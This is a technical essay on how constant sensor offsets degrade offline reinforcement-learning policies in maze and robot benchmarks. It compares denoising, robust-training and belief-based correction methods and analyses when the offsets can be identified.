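In maze2d, only the goal gives a reward, and a random policy occasionally reaches it. If the random policy earns 10 on average and the expert 260, a policy that never reaches the goal scores 100 × (0 − 10)/250 = −4. With the exchange-rate series, IQL averaged −4.5 on maze2d-medium, and both IQL and TD3+BC averaged −2.3 on maze2d-large. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.2 in each case, which suggests that the policies almost never reached the goal.

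*Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) reports that even the training data have negative average scores, −3.46 for the medium maze and −1.71 for the large one. In these data, the ball travels to randomly chosen places and rarely stays at the goal used for testing. Offline reinforcement learning can combine pieces of these trips into a direct route to that goal, but the policy can follow the route only if it receives the ball's correct position.

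### How a policy gets stuck at a wall

Suppose a wall crosses the maze from west to east, five metres from the southern edge. Its only opening lies between three and four metres from the western edge, and the goal is on the far side. The maze robot stands at (1.5, 4). The offset is (2, 0), so the sensor reads (3.5, 4).

In the training data, a robot at (3.5, 4) was directly south of the opening and had to go north to reach the goal, so the policy pushes north. The robot hits the wall at (1.5, 5), where its sensor reads (3.5, 5). That reading corresponds to the middle of the opening, so the policy pushes north again.

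The robot is now stuck. Its position reading no longer changes, and its velocity reading correctly drops to zero. An agent with memory could detect that its pushes have no effect, but this policy receives only the current reading. A diffusion policy may occasionally draw a sideways push, but each draw comes from the same distribution, which is weighted toward north. The Q value of pushing north also stays high, because the goal was close to the reported position in the training data.

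Starting in front of the real opening doesn't help. If the robot stands at (3.5, 4), its sensor reads (5.5, 4), so the policy steers it two metres west before turning north, and it ends up at the same piece of wall. Even if it got through, it would try to stop two metres west of the goal, where its sensor reads the goal's coordinates.

In this example, every position reading is familiar from training, but other offsets produce unfamiliar ones. This happens easily in the ant mazes because a planner chose the recorded routes. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that this left the data with narrow coverage. A shifted reading may place the ant well away from any recorded route.

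Diffusion Q-learning can do badly when its training data have gaps. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ada, Oztop and Ugur (2023) trained it on maze2d-large. It scored 189.1 with the full data and 13.1 when the data left out several regions of the maze. The missing regions included the goal, so the drop may partly reflect having less information about where to find the reward, and not only how the policy handles unfamiliar positions.

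### The effect of offset size

To test how much offset size matters, Ada and colleagues multiplied the offsets by 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for all five series on the two maze2d tasks and the three D4RL ant mazes. Diffusion Q-learning's average score already dropped sharply at 0.25, so most of the loss occurs even without the very large offsets of the main test.

A simple model shows why the drop can come so early. Suppose the robot succeeds only if the offset is at most half a metre in each of the two coordinates, because otherwise it misses an opening or stops outside the goal. Suppose also that the full-size offsets in the two coordinates are independent and spread evenly between −5 and 5 metres. At a quarter of full size, they lie between −1.25 and 1.25 metres. Each coordinate then has a 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 chance of being within the tolerance, and the chance that both are is 0.4² = 0.16.

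| Offset scale | Success rate in the simple model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.75 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1% |

Once most offsets exceed the tolerance, larger offsets can do little more harm. These numbers show only that the loss depends more on the offset's size relative to the precision the task requires than on its size relative to the maze. They are not estimates for the real mazes, where some routes have no narrow openings and a robot can reach the goal by luck.

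The cube task fits this explanation. The gripper has to be in nearly the right place to grasp a cube, and Flow Q-learning almost never succeeded even though the offsets were only a quarter of their full size. But the task also has offsets in 17 dimensions instead of two, so the result does not show whether the need for precision or the number of offset dimensions did more harm.

### Limits of the benchmark

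Ada and colleagues report no test of the same policies in the same mazes with random noise as large as the offsets, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from the offsets being constant and how much from their size. Random noise alone can cause a near-total loss on other tasks. In *DMBP*, Yang and Xu (2024) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the readings of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and the score of Diffusion Q-learning fell from 92.9 to 4.8. On Walker2d, another two-legged robot, noise twice as large lowered the score only from 109.6 to 93.3.

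A test in which the offset changed every 50 steps allows a partial comparison with offsets that stayed constant for the whole episode. On the smallest ant maze, Diffusion Q-learning scored 38.7 with the changing offset and 16.1 with the constant one, perhaps because a change can free an ant that is stuck at a wall. On the other three tasks, scores were slightly lower with the changing offset (for example, 8.7 instead of 10.0 on maze2d-medium).

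The offsets are also much larger than the calibration errors measured on robots. In the kitchen task, the base joint starts anywhere between −1.5 and 0.17 radians, a range of about 96 degrees, so offsets scaled to this range can be tens of degrees. The largest correction Lu and colleagues estimated for a humanoid's joints was about 1.4 degrees, or 1.5 per cent of that 96-degree range. The scaling test did not include the kitchen task, and its smallest nonzero factor was 0.25, so the benchmark does not show how errors this small affect performance. They could still matter in precise work, as offsets of a few millimetres did in the peg, gear and nut test on a real arm.

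The choice of series matters less for uncorrected policies than for methods that forecast. An uncorrected policy has no memory of past episodes, so its performance depends on the sizes and directions of the offsets but not on their order. The order is essential for forecasting, and there is little reason to expect a drifting sensor to follow the daily pattern of electricity demand.

Adding random noise would probably change the scores in the table little, since most are already close to those of a random policy. The lack of noise, like the wide spread of starting states, matters mainly for correction methods.

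In a small additional test on maze2d-large, Ada and colleagues both shifted and rescaled the position readings. Diffusion Q-learning scored 1.8, compared with 3.5 for offsets alone. The score with offsets alone was already so low that the test could hardly show how much harm the rescaling did.

All eight tasks are simulated. If a simulated ball pushes against a wall for hundreds of steps, the only effect is that it earns no reward. A real robot that made the same mistake could damage its motors or whatever it was pushing against.

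## Defences designed for noise and attacks

Some existing defences against bad sensor readings clean each reading before the policy receives it, while others train the policy to react less to errors. Ada and colleagues tested one of each kind, the denoiser DMBP and the robust training method RORL, on their benchmark of constant offsets. Both methods were designed for random noise and adversarial attacks.

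### How DMBP cleans a reading

DMBP (diffusion model-based predictor) is a network placed between the sensors and the policy. It needs no changes to the policy, so Yang and Xu used the same DMBP with five offline methods. It learns only from clean data. *ADG* (2025) criticises this because the method cannot handle errors in the training data, but in the offset setting those data are clean.

At step t, DMBP receives the current reading, the previous action and its own state estimates from earlier steps. Yang and Xu kept the last four estimates in every task whose settings they list. DMBP treats the reading as the true state with moderate noise added, and starts denoising from there. It runs a few backward diffusion steps, and the user chooses how many to suit the expected noise. Yang and Xu run this process 50 times in parallel and average the results into one state estimate. The policy acts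 on this estimate, which also joins the history for the next step.

A mistake in one estimate can therefore spoil the next. Ordinary diffusion training does not prepare the network for this, because every history it sees in training is correct. Yang and Xu replaced the usual loss with a non-Markovian one that covers M consecutive steps:

L = E[ ‖ε̂ₜ − εₜ‖² + Σ ‖ε̂ₘ − εₘ‖² ], with the sum over m = t + 1, …, t + M − 1.

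As before, ε is the noise mixed in and ε̂ is the network's estimate of it. To compute ε̂ₜ, the network receives the true earlier states. For the later terms, its own estimates replace the true states from step t onwards, so it has to predict well from an imperfect history. With M = 1, the sum disappears, leaving the ordinary loss. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a denoiser trained with M = 1 accumulated severe errors as training went on. Performance improved with larger M and levelled off at about M = 6.

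Yang and Xu tested DMBP on Gaussian noise, uniform noise and two attacks. One attack searches for the reading that changes the policy's action most, and the other searches for the reading that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest Q. The table shows some of the results for Gaussian noise. "Expert" data come from a skilled policy, and "replay" data were collected while training a mediocre one.

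| Robot and data | Noise (standard deviation) | Policy | Clean score | With noise | With noise and DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.05 | Diffusion Q-learning | 92.9 | 4.8 | 75.2 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.05 | RORL | 108.5 | 15.4 | 55.7 |
| Hopper, replay | 0.10 | Diffusion Q-learning | 95.7 | 25.9 | 85.9 |
| Hopper, replay | 0.10 | RORL | 103.1 | 85.9 | 103.2 |
| Walker2d, replay | 0.15 | Diffusion Q-learning | 93.1 | 19.2 | 91.3 |
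| Walker2d, replay | 0.15 | RORL | 88.7 | 89.4 | 89.0 |

DMBP recovered most of the performance that Diffusion Q-learning had lost to noise, but it was less reliable against attacks. On Hopper with expert data, for example, Diffusion Q-learning scored 66.7 under the low-Q attack without DMBP and 59.2 with it.

DMBP can also fill in missing sensor channels. Yang and Xu hid up to five state dimensions, and DMBP reconstructed them well enough to raise the policies' scores considerably. If engineers know which channels have an offset, they could discard those readings and let DMBP reconstruct them. But in the test, the channels went missing only from the second step onwards, so DMBP had a complete and correct first state, which it would not have in the offset setting because the first reading is already wrong.

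### Why a denoiser can leave an offset in place

The derivation of DMBP's loss assumes that the agent knows the initial state perfectly. In the offset setting, an agent with that knowledge would hardly need a denoiser, because it could work out b from the first reading.

Without it, DMBP has to start from the offset reading. If the maze robot is at (2, 3) and its sensor reads (2, 5), the first state estimate is (2, 5). After the robot moves one metre north through open space, DMBP should predict (2, 6), which matches the new sensor reading. The trajectory is two metres too far north, but each step is physically correct. If the recorded data contain a similar trajectory at those coordinates, the denoiser has no basis for changing the estimates.

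A simple linear filter shows why even a correct start would not help for long. Let uₜ₋₁ be the movement that the last action caused, and let the filter compute

ŝₜ = (1 − g)(ŝₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₁) + g · oₜ,

where g is the weight on the new reading. If the reading's error is eₜ, the estimate's error dₜ = ŝₜ − sₜ follows

dₜ = (1 − g)dₜ₋₁ + g · eₜ.

As with the robot on the straight track, independent noise partly cancels, while a constant offset remains in full if the filter starts from the first reading. If the filter starts from the correct value, the error still grows towards the full offset, because every new reading pulls the estimate the same way. With g = 0.2 and an offset of 1 metre, the error after t steps is 1 − 0.8ᵗ metres, or 0.89 metres after ten steps.

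DMBP is more flexible than this filter and could in principle learn to resist that pull. But its training does little to teach this, because Yang and Xu draw fresh noise for every step and begin each training history with true states. The network is never trained on a history and a current reading that share the same error.

A collision could still reveal the offset. If the robot hits a wall where its readings indicate open floor, its measured movement will differ from the expected movement. But a denoiser built for small and medium noise would have to shift its estimate by metres, and the collision would soon drop out of its four-step history.

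### How RORL trains a less sensitive policy

*RORL* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) changes how the policy and value function learn instead of correcting the reading. For each recorded state s, it samples 10 or 20 nearby states ŝ, each within ε of s in every coordinate, and uses them in training both.

- It smooths the policy. Among the nearby states, RORL finds the one at which the policy's action distribution differs most from the distribution at s, and training reduces that difference.
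- It smooths the value function by penalising the gap δ = Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a). A positive gap costs 0.8δ² and a negative one 0.2δ², because overestimating the value of an unfamiliar state is more dangerous than underestimating it.
- It penalises unfamiliar states and actions. RORL trains ten Q networks and measures how far they disagree about ŝ and the action the policy would take there. Where data are scarce the networks tend to disagree more, and training lowers their values accordingly.

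The penalty matters because smoothing alone can spread high values from recorded states to states the data doesn't cover. When Yang and colleagues removed one part at a time and attacked the resulting policies on Walker2d, removing this penalty did the most damage and removing the value function smoothing did the least.

In 2022, RORL averaged 85.7 over 15 datasets for walking and hopping robots with correct readings, slightly above the 82.9 of EDAC, the best earlier method in the comparison. Yang and colleagues used training radii of at most 0.01 for this test. For the attack tests, they raised the radii to as much as 0.07 and allowed test errors of up to 0.3. RORL withstood the attacks better than the two other methods with several Q networks. All these distances refer to normalised readings, so an error of 0.3 means 0.3 standard deviations of the affected coordinate.

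In the later results in the table above, this robustness varied by task. Noise did not lower RORL's score on Walker2d, but on HalfCheetah the score fell from 108.5 to 15.4. Yang and Xu did not normalise the readings before adding noise, so their noise levels are not directly comparable with the radii in the 2022 study.

In the maze tests by Ada and colleagues, RORL smoothed the policy within a radius of 0.03 for each coordinate. In one maze2d-large test, the uncorrected readings were wrong by an average straight-line distance of 5.51 units. Even if that error were split equally between the two position coordinates, each would be off by about 3.9 units, or 130 times the radius.

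This comparison assumes that both numbers are in the same units. Ada and colleagues list normalisation as off for RORL, which suggests they are. If normalisation was on, the radius would be 0.03 standard deviations. A coordinate that spans 10 units cannot have a standard deviation above 5, so the radius would be at most 0.15 units, still about 26 times smaller than 3.9.

Smoothing on this scale encourages the policy to act similarly at points a few centimetres apart, if a unit is a metre. It barely restricts how much the policy's actions can differ between two separate corridors. The penalty on unfamiliar states does not help either if the shifted reading lies in a corridor that the data cover well. A smoothing radius large enough to cover the offset would bring back the earlier problem that no single action suits every position within that radius.

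### Scores with constant offsets

In the main comparison by Ada and colleagues, the agent first subtracts a forecast of the offset from every reading, then DMBP cleans the result and the policy acts on it. To show what DMBP adds, this version should therefore be compared with the forecast alone. They report that a naive combination, which relies on the true initial state, underperforms, but they give no scores for it. The scores below are for Diffusion Q-learning, averaged over the five sets of offsets.

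| Task | No correction | Forecast alone | Forecast, then DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-medium | 10.0 | 37.2 | 34.6 |
| maze2d-large | 3.5 | 7.1 | 12.1 |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse | 16.1 | 44.9 | 51.4 |
| antmaze-medium-diverse | 18.9 | 42.1 | 40.1 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 6.0 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| kitchen-complete | 13.8 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| Average | 11.4 | 26.9 | 27.6 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the forecast. Adding DMBP to it raised the score on two tasks and lowered it on four. Ada and colleagues also ran some of the mazes with three other policies (TD3+BC, IQL and RORL). Over all 14 combinations of task and policy, DMBP raised the score in seven and lowered it in seven, with an average gain of 0.6 points.

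Even this small gain may overstate how well DMBP would work in practice. DMBP needs a setting for the expected noise level, and Ada and colleagues tried several at test time and reported the best one for each task. A deployed agent could not choose its setting that way.

Adding DMBP to the forecast also did little to reduce the errors in the state estimates. In the maze2d-large test where raw readings had a mean error of 5.51 units, the forecast alone reduced the mean error to 1.76, and adding DMBP reduced it only to 1.69. The largest error was 6.28 with or without DMBP.

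This is what one would expect if DMBP cannot detect a constant error. Let b̂ be the forecast for an episode. After the subtraction, the agent has

o − b̂ = s + (b − b̂),

and b − b̂ is constant for the whole episode too. The forecast makes the offset smaller without turning it into noise. If b is 4 metres and b̂ is 3, DMBP receives readings that are all wrong by 1 metre in the same direction.

RORL's results are harder to interpret. In maze2d-large, it averaged 2.8 when acting on raw readings, no better than Diffusion Q-learning (3.5) or TD3+BC (3.0). Ada and colleagues conclude that policies designed to withstand noise and attacks fail to cope with changing offsets, which would be reasonable based on this maze alone.

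In maze2d-medium, however, RORL averaged 50.0 without any correction, while Diffusion Q-learning, IQL and TD3+BC all scored 10.0 or less. RORL scored between 33.7 and 80.7 on all five sets of offsets, so its average does not depend on a single favourable set. With the exchange-rate offsets, it scored 60.9 on raw readings but only 10.0 after the forecast correction, so correcting with a poor forecast was worse than not correcting.

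So robust training can help by itself, at least in one maze. The reason is unclear, because the smoothing radius is too small to cover the offsets and RORL differs from the other policies in several ways besides smoothing. For example, it rewards the policy for varied actions, which might help a ball stuck at a wall get past it. But this feature did not help in the larger maze, where routes are longer and getting past a wall by chance may matter less.

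To find out, one could train the same algorithm without smoothing or the penalty on unfamiliar states, and run it in both mazes with the same offsets. Ada and colleagues report no such test. They also don't give RORL's clean score for maze2d-medium, so the share of its performance lost to offsets there is unknown. They tested RORL only in the two maze2d tasks, so the result may not extend to the ant mazes or the robot arms.

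### Sets of possible states

An agent can also admit that it does not know its state and choose an action that is acceptable in every state it might be in. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations*, combine this caution with memory. Their agent keeps a set M of possible true states and picks the action

a = argmax over a of [ min over s in M of Q(s, a) ],

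which is the action with the best worst case. The set works as a simplified belief, with no probabilities attached.

At the start, M contains every state within ε of the first reading. After each action, the agent works out which states it could have reached from those in M and keeps only the ones within ε of the new reading. This use of memory rules out states that a single reading would allow.

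The combination worked well against attacks. Sun and Zheng tested it in a small continuous world where the agent has to find gold and avoid a bomb. They allowed errors of up to 0.5 and used an attack that searches for the most damaging reading. The full method scored 176 on average, compared with 45.7 for an agent that used memory to make a single best guess and −71 for an agent with caution but no memory.

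With a constant offset, the set can fail to shrink. Suppose ε is 2 metres, and the maze robot is 3 metres north of the southern wall while its sensor reads 5. The possible positions run from 3 to 7 metres. After the robot moves 1 metre north through open space, they run from 4 to 8. The new reading of 6 allows the same range, so the agent cannot rule out any of these positions.

If the error changes from +2 to −1 metre during the move, the sensor reads 3 metres. That reading allows positions from 1 to 5 metres, so only those from 4 to 5 remain in the set. An attacker who keeps changing the error therefore gives the agent information that it would not get under a constant offset. With a constant offset, the set can shrink only if the agent would have moved differently from some of the possible positions, for instance because a wall was in the way.

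For large state spaces, Sun and Zheng replace the exact set with samples from a neural network with memory, which they train on episodes with random attacks. For video games, they use a diffusion model to clean the image. This method relies on attacked images rarely looking like any frame the game can produce. But an offset position reading often looks valid, because it is the correct reading for another part of the maze.

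The method also needs training interaction with an undisturbed environment and a bound on the error, and the offset setting provides neither. The image version is less sensitive to the bound. Sun and Zheng name learning from recorded data as future work. Their main experiments used three kinds of attack and no constant offsets.

### Steering back to familiar states

Other offline methods teach the policy to return to states that the data cover when it drifts away from them. Some train it so that the states it reaches next resemble those in the data. Others use a learned dynamics model to predict which actions lead back. Researchers call this state correction, although it changes the robot's actual state and does not correct the sensor reading.

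State correction relies on an accurate reading of the agent's position. Suppose the maze robot is in the middle of a corridor that the dataset covers well, but its offset reading lies inside a wall, 1 metre north of the nearest recorded position. The policy may then steer 1 metre south to bring the reading back to a recorded position, and drive the robot into the wall on the south side of the corridor. The policy can also fail to correct when it should, because a robot in a part of the maze with no data can have a reading that falls in a well-covered corridor.

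Methods that use a dynamics model have an additional weakness, because the model predicts the next state from the one it receives. In open space, the predicted movement is still right. Near a wall, the model may predict free movement where the robot will collide, or a collision where the way is clear. Ada and colleagues did not include a state-correction method in their comparison, so their benchmark has no score to compare with those of DMBP and RORL.

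## What actions and their effects can reveal about an offset

DMBP and RORL both work from the reading itself, which is wrong throughout the episode. But the change from one reading to the next is correct, and an agent that remembers its actions can check which positions would explain that change. If the maze robot pushes north and does not move, it is probably just south of a wall. Subtracting that position from the reading gives the offset.

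### The belief over the offset

The change at step t is free of the offset:

Δoₜ = oₜ − oₜ₋₁ = sₜ − sₜ₋₁.

For the last w steps, Ada and colleagues write the action-effect sequence as

τ = [ …, (Δoₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂), (Δoₜ, aₜ₋₁) ].

Two episodes with the same true states and actions produce the same sequence of actions and observed changes, even if their offsets differ. The sequence is therefore evidence about the true state sₜ. Since b = oₜ − sₜ, once oₜ is observed, a belief about the state determines a belief about the offset b, and vice versa.

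The exact belief follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent knows the transition probabilities T and the density ρ of starting states, and has a prior p(b) over offsets. If the offset is b, the true states must have been o₀ − b, o₁ − b and so on. The probability of the readings is then the density of starting at o₀ − b, times the probability of each later transition. Multiplying by the prior gives

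p(b | readings, actions) ∝ p(b) · ρ(o₀ − b) · ∏ T(oₖ₊₁ − b | oₖ − b, aₖ),

with the product over k = 0, …, t − 1. Dividing by the total over all b turns the right-hand side into probabilities. The agent's choices of action add no factor, because it made them from readings it already has, without knowing b. Their probability is the same for every candidate offset and cancels.

After each new reading, the agent only has to multiply its belief by one more transition probability. If the dynamics are deterministic, the update eliminates every offset that contradicts the new reading.

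Ada and colleagues note that a uniform starting distribution gives no information about the offset b. This holds if the prior over b is also flat, except that the first reading o₀ minus b must lie inside the maze. With a narrower prior, the first reading can reveal a lot about b. Suppose positions run from 0 to 10 metres and the offset lies between −5 and 5 metres. A first reading of 14 metres means that the offset is at least 4 metres, so the robot started within a metre of the far end.

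Roboticists have used this kind of calculation for decades. *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 2011, first published in 1999) describes a robot that has a map but does not know its position on it. At first, the robot treats every position as equally likely. When it detects a door, its belief gains a peak at every door on the map. When it moves a metre, the whole belief shifts with it. When it detects a door again, most of the probability gathers at the one place that fits both detections. The method guided two robots through museums.

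In the offset problem, changes in the readings play the same role as wheel counts do for the robot described by Fox and colleagues, and collisions play the same role as its door detections. The offset problem is easier in one respect. A belief over b never spreads, because the offset is constant and the changes in the readings are exact, whereas the robot's belief spreads a little with every movement because wheel counts are imprecise.

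Obtaining T is harder. A localising robot has a map, but an agent trained offline must learn from recorded transitions alone what each action does at each place.

### When an offset leaves no trace

Consider two candidate offsets, b and b′, that differ by d = b − b′. If b′ is correct instead of b, every true state of the episode was shifted by d. The two candidates explain the transitions equally well if

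T(s′ + d | s + d, a) = T(s′ | s, a)

for every transition along the way. Then only the prior and the starting density can separate them, and more data of the same kind will not help.

Open floor satisfies this condition for any shift that keeps the whole path clear of walls. A wall breaks the condition, but only in the direction perpendicular to the wall. When the maze robot bumps into a long east–west wall, the collision determines its northward position and hence the northward entry of b. The robot could still be anywhere along the wall, so the eastward entry remains unknown until something also stops it in the east–west direction.

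Gravity can reveal an offset without a collision. Suppose an arm link carries 1 kilogram half a metre from its joint, and θ is its angle from hanging straight down. Holding the link still takes a torque of 4.905 · sin θ newton metres. If that torque is 4.25 newton metres, θ is either 60° or 120°, so an encoder reading of 75° means an offset of either 15° or −45°. Raising the link by 5° distinguishes the two, because the holding torque rises to 4.45 newton metres if the link started at 60° and falls to 4.02 if it started at 120°.

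Gravity does not reveal the offset of a joint that turns about a vertical axis, because it acts on the joint equally at every angle. That offset stays hidden until the joint reaches its limit or the arm touches something whose position the agent knows. Even at a joint where gravity's effect varies with the angle, the agent cannot use that effect to detect an offset if a low-level controller cancels gravity and the agent does not see the torque the controller applies.

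Rewards can also reveal position. In maze2d, only the goal gives a reward, so receiving one would mean the ball is within the goal's radius. An agent that receives rewards during the test could include them in its belief, but it would have to reach the goal first. FORL's action-effect sequence contains no rewards.

### The linear case

For linear dynamics, a short calculation shows exactly which offsets an agent can identify. Suppose a tank of water loses a tenth of its excess temperature every minute. If x is its temperature above room temperature, u is the heater's contribution, and x′ is the value of x a minute later, then x′ = 0.9x + u. With the heater off, a tank 20 degrees above room temperature cools to 18 degrees above it in one minute.

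A tank cools by 10% of its temperature in degrees at each step, and a thermometer that reads 5 degrees too high shows 25 and then 23. If the tank had really been at 25 degrees, it would have cooled by 2.5 degrees, so the observed drop of 2 degrees implies a true starting temperature of 20. One transition is therefore enough to identify the offset. A cart that moves u metres per step follows x′ = x + u, so it moves the same distance whether it starts at 20 metres or 25, and the offset can't be determined from any number of position readings.

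In general, let the state be a vector with x′ = Ax + Bu and let the reading be y = x + b. The agent knows the matrices A and B, and nothing limits where the state may start. Subtracting the predicted next reading from the actual one leaves

y′ − Ay − Bu = (Ax + Bu + b) − A(x + b) − Bu = (I − A)b,

where I is the identity matrix. The agent can compute the left-hand side. If I − A has an inverse, multiplying by it gives b from a single transition. The inverse exists exactly when A does not have 1 as an eigenvalue, meaning that no nonzero vector v satisfies Av = v.

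If such a v exists, no amount of data can identify the offset. Replacing the state x with x + v and the offset b with b − v leaves the first reading unchanged. The next state is then A(x + v) + Bu = x′ + v, so the readings match again, and they keep matching under any sequence of actions. The offset is therefore identifiable exactly when A has no eigenvalue of 1.

Even when A has this eigenvalue, some entries of b may be identifiable. For a simplified ball with position p and velocity v, where p′ = p + v and v′ = 0.9v + u, the entries of (I − A)b are −b_v and 0.1b_v. A velocity offset shows up at once because the velocity reading disagrees with the change in position. The position offset appears in neither entry. The maze2d benchmark puts its offsets in the position coordinates, so away from the walls it is close to this unfavourable case.

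Random disturbances in the motion slow the estimation of an offset but don't change which offsets are identifiable. If each step of x′ = 0.9x + u includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, then y′ − 0.9y − u equals 0.1b plus that noise. Multiplying by 10 gives an estimate of b with a standard error of 1.0, and averaging over 100 transitions reduces the standard error to 0.1. For x′ = ax + u, the standard error after n transitions is 0.1/(|1 − a|√n).

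| Dynamics | Error after 1 transition | After 100 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x′ = 0.9x + u | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| x′ = 0.99x + u | 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| x′ = x + u | b does not appear | b does not appear | b does not appear |

An offset can thus be identifiable in principle and still be out of reach in an episode of a few hundred steps.

Errors in the agent's model do more lasting damage than noise. Suppose the model has the tank retaining 0.89 of its excess temperature each minute, when the true figure is 0.9. The agent then overestimates the offset by one-eleventh of the tank's true excess temperature, or about 1.8 degrees when that excess is 20. Averaging more readings at that temperature does not remove the error. Because an offline agent has to learn its model from data, model error matters as much as noise.

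Control engineers treated the linear problem long ago. Friedland (1969), in *Treatment of Bias in Recursive Filtering*, considered a constant unknown bias in the dynamics, the measurements or both. The usual approach had been to add the bias to the list of unknown state variables and estimate everything together. Friedland proved that one can instead run the filter as if there were no bias, estimate the bias from the filter's prediction errors, and add a correction at the end:

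x̂ = x̃ + V b̂.

Here x̃ is the state estimate that ignores the bias, b̂ is the estimated bias, and the matrix V converts b̂ into a correction to the state estimate. In the tank example, x̃ is the reading y, the prediction error is 0.1b plus noise, and V is −1. *Notes on Separate Bias Estimation* (1978) interprets the method as estimating a constant embedded in white noise, as the averaging above does.

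Haessig and Friedland's *Separate-bias estimation with reduced-order Kalman filters* treats a case even closer to the offset problem, with noise-free measurements and a constant unknown bias. Noise-free measurements allow a smaller filter. In the offset problem, only the offset b needs to be estimated, because subtracting it from the observation o gives the state, o − b.

These filters describe the belief by one best estimate and a spread around it, which is enough for the tank but not for a maze. Fox and colleagues point out that localisation methods based on Kalman filters, the standard filters of this type, cannot represent several separate possibilities and usually need the robot's approximate starting position.

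### A ten-cell corridor

A robot in a corridor with walls at both ends shows how separate possibilities arise and disappear. The corridor has ten cells, numbered from left to right, and each action moves the robot one cell unless a wall blocks it. The robot starts in cell 7 with an offset of 5, so its sensor reads 12. It knows the corridor's layout but not its cell or the offset, and it considers all ten cells equally likely. It then tries to move right four times.

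| Event | Reading | Possible current cells | Possible offsets | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 10 |
| Free move right | 13 | 2 to 10 | 3 to 11 | 9 |
| Free move right | 14 | 3 to 10 | 4 to 11 | 8 |
| Free move right | 15 | 4 to 10 | 5 to 11 | 7 |
| Blocked move right | 15 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Each free move rules out only one offset, the one that would have put the robot against the right-hand wall, while the blocked move rules out six.

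The number of moves matters less than how many different cells the robot visits. If the robot moves back and forth between two neighbouring cells a hundred times, nine of the ten cells remain possible, because every move after the first would have succeeded from all nine.

If the wheels sometimes slip, a blocked move is no longer conclusive. Suppose a push on open floor fails one time in ten. After three free moves and one failed push, cell 10 has a probability of 1/(1 + 6 × 0.1) = 62.5 per cent, because the failure is a tenth as likely from each of the other six cells. Pushing against the same obstacle again is informative, since a second failure raises the probability to 94 per cent and a third to 99.4 per cent.

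### Symmetry in two dimensions

In a maze, even a clear collision may be consistent with several locations. Ada and colleagues describe an agent that moves north for three steps and then hits a wall. These actions and their effects are consistent with four separate regions, each just south of a different wall and with enough open floor to its south for the three steps.

Further collisions help only if they rule out some of the robot's remaining possible positions. For example, a maze might have two identical square rooms, 10 metres apart, whose doors open south onto a shared corridor. If the robot pushes north until it stops, then east until it stops, it must be in the north-eastern corner of one of the rooms. Two offsets, 10 metres apart, remain possible, and no movement within the room can show which is correct. The robot has to go out into the corridor and drive east until it reaches the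 end wall. It will travel 10 metres further if it started in the western room.

Some localisation problems have no solution even with unlimited exploration. *Discrete Localization* (LaValle, 2020) describes a robot that has a map of a grid but doesn't know its starting cell or direction. Its only sensor detects whether it moved. In *Solving the Passive Localization Problem* (LaValle, 2020), the robot first explores a bent path of five cells. The number of possible combinations of cell and direction falls from 20 at the start to two after two moves and one after three. LaValle then closes the path into a loop of eight cells. The loop looks the same when rotated by a quarter turn, so four combinations remain possible however long the robot drives.

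An offset in position causes less trouble because it shifts the map without rotating it, so the maze robot's north is still true north. On LaValle's loop, the robot could move east and then north without being blocked from only one starting cell.

No finite maze looks the same after a shift. If the whole maze moved a metre east, its eastern edge would extend into what was wall before. An agent that knows the layout of a connected maze and moves without noise can therefore always identify the position offset by exploring every reachable part. So the ambiguity that Ada and colleagues describe arises because the robot has explored only part of the maze so far, unless the maze contains identical rooms with no route between them.

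Full exploration is often unnecessary. In *Almost-Sensorless Localization*, O'Kane and LaValle (2005) gave a robot only a compass, a contact sensor and a map. The robot chooses a direction, drives until it hits something, then chooses another. They proved that in any polygonal environment without interior obstacles, some sequence of directions leaves only one possible position, and they gave an algorithm for finding it. The proof does not cover mazes with walls detached from the outer boundary. The offset agent has more information than this robot, because it can also work out from its readings how far it moved.

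O'Kane and LaValle (2007), in *Localization With Limited Sensing*, showed that no localization algorithm works if a robot with a contact sensor has, instead of a compass, a device that measures only how far it has turned. If an offset affected the heading as well as the position, the agent would no longer have a reliable compass, and rotational symmetry would matter again. Symmetry also limits localization in Alam, Bobadilla and Shell (2017), *Space-efficient filters for mobile robot localization from discrete limit cycles*, where the robot has only a contact sensor and a clock.

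### Why seeking the goal may reveal nothing

So far the agent has only interpreted whatever happened to it, which LaValle calls passive localisation. In active localisation, the agent chooses its actions to narrow down the possibilities as much as it can. The distinction matters because a policy trained to reach a goal is not trained to collect evidence about its sensor, and may steer the agent away from the places where that evidence is available.

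Suppose the goal in the ten-cell corridor is cell 6. The robot starts in cell 4 with an offset of −1, so its sensor reads 3. It moves right three times, reads 6, and stops in cell 7. The three unblocked moves leave seven possible cells, and standing still rules out none of them. The robot stays one cell past the goal for the rest of the episode, and its sensor keeps reading 6, which gives no sign of the error.

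A larger offset might have driven the robot into a wall, which would have provided evidence of the offset. The robot stuck at a wall in the earlier maze example had plenty of this evidence, but its policy had no memory, so it could not use it.

*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) gives a general version of this problem for hidden changes in a machine's dynamics, such as a weakened motor. Suppose the deployed policy never takes an action in a state where the changed machine behaves differently from the original one. Every transition, and therefore every trajectory, then has the same probability in both machines, so no statistic of the recorded behaviour can detect the change. To detect it, the agent has to intervene, for example by using a motor that the current task does not need.

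The same argument applies to offsets if one compares two candidate offsets instead of two machines. As long as the policy stays where the shift d does not affect the transitions, both candidates give the same distribution of readings. The consequences are worse for offsets, because a hidden offset can ruin the current task without leaving evidence, while a weakened motor that the policy never uses does the task no harm.

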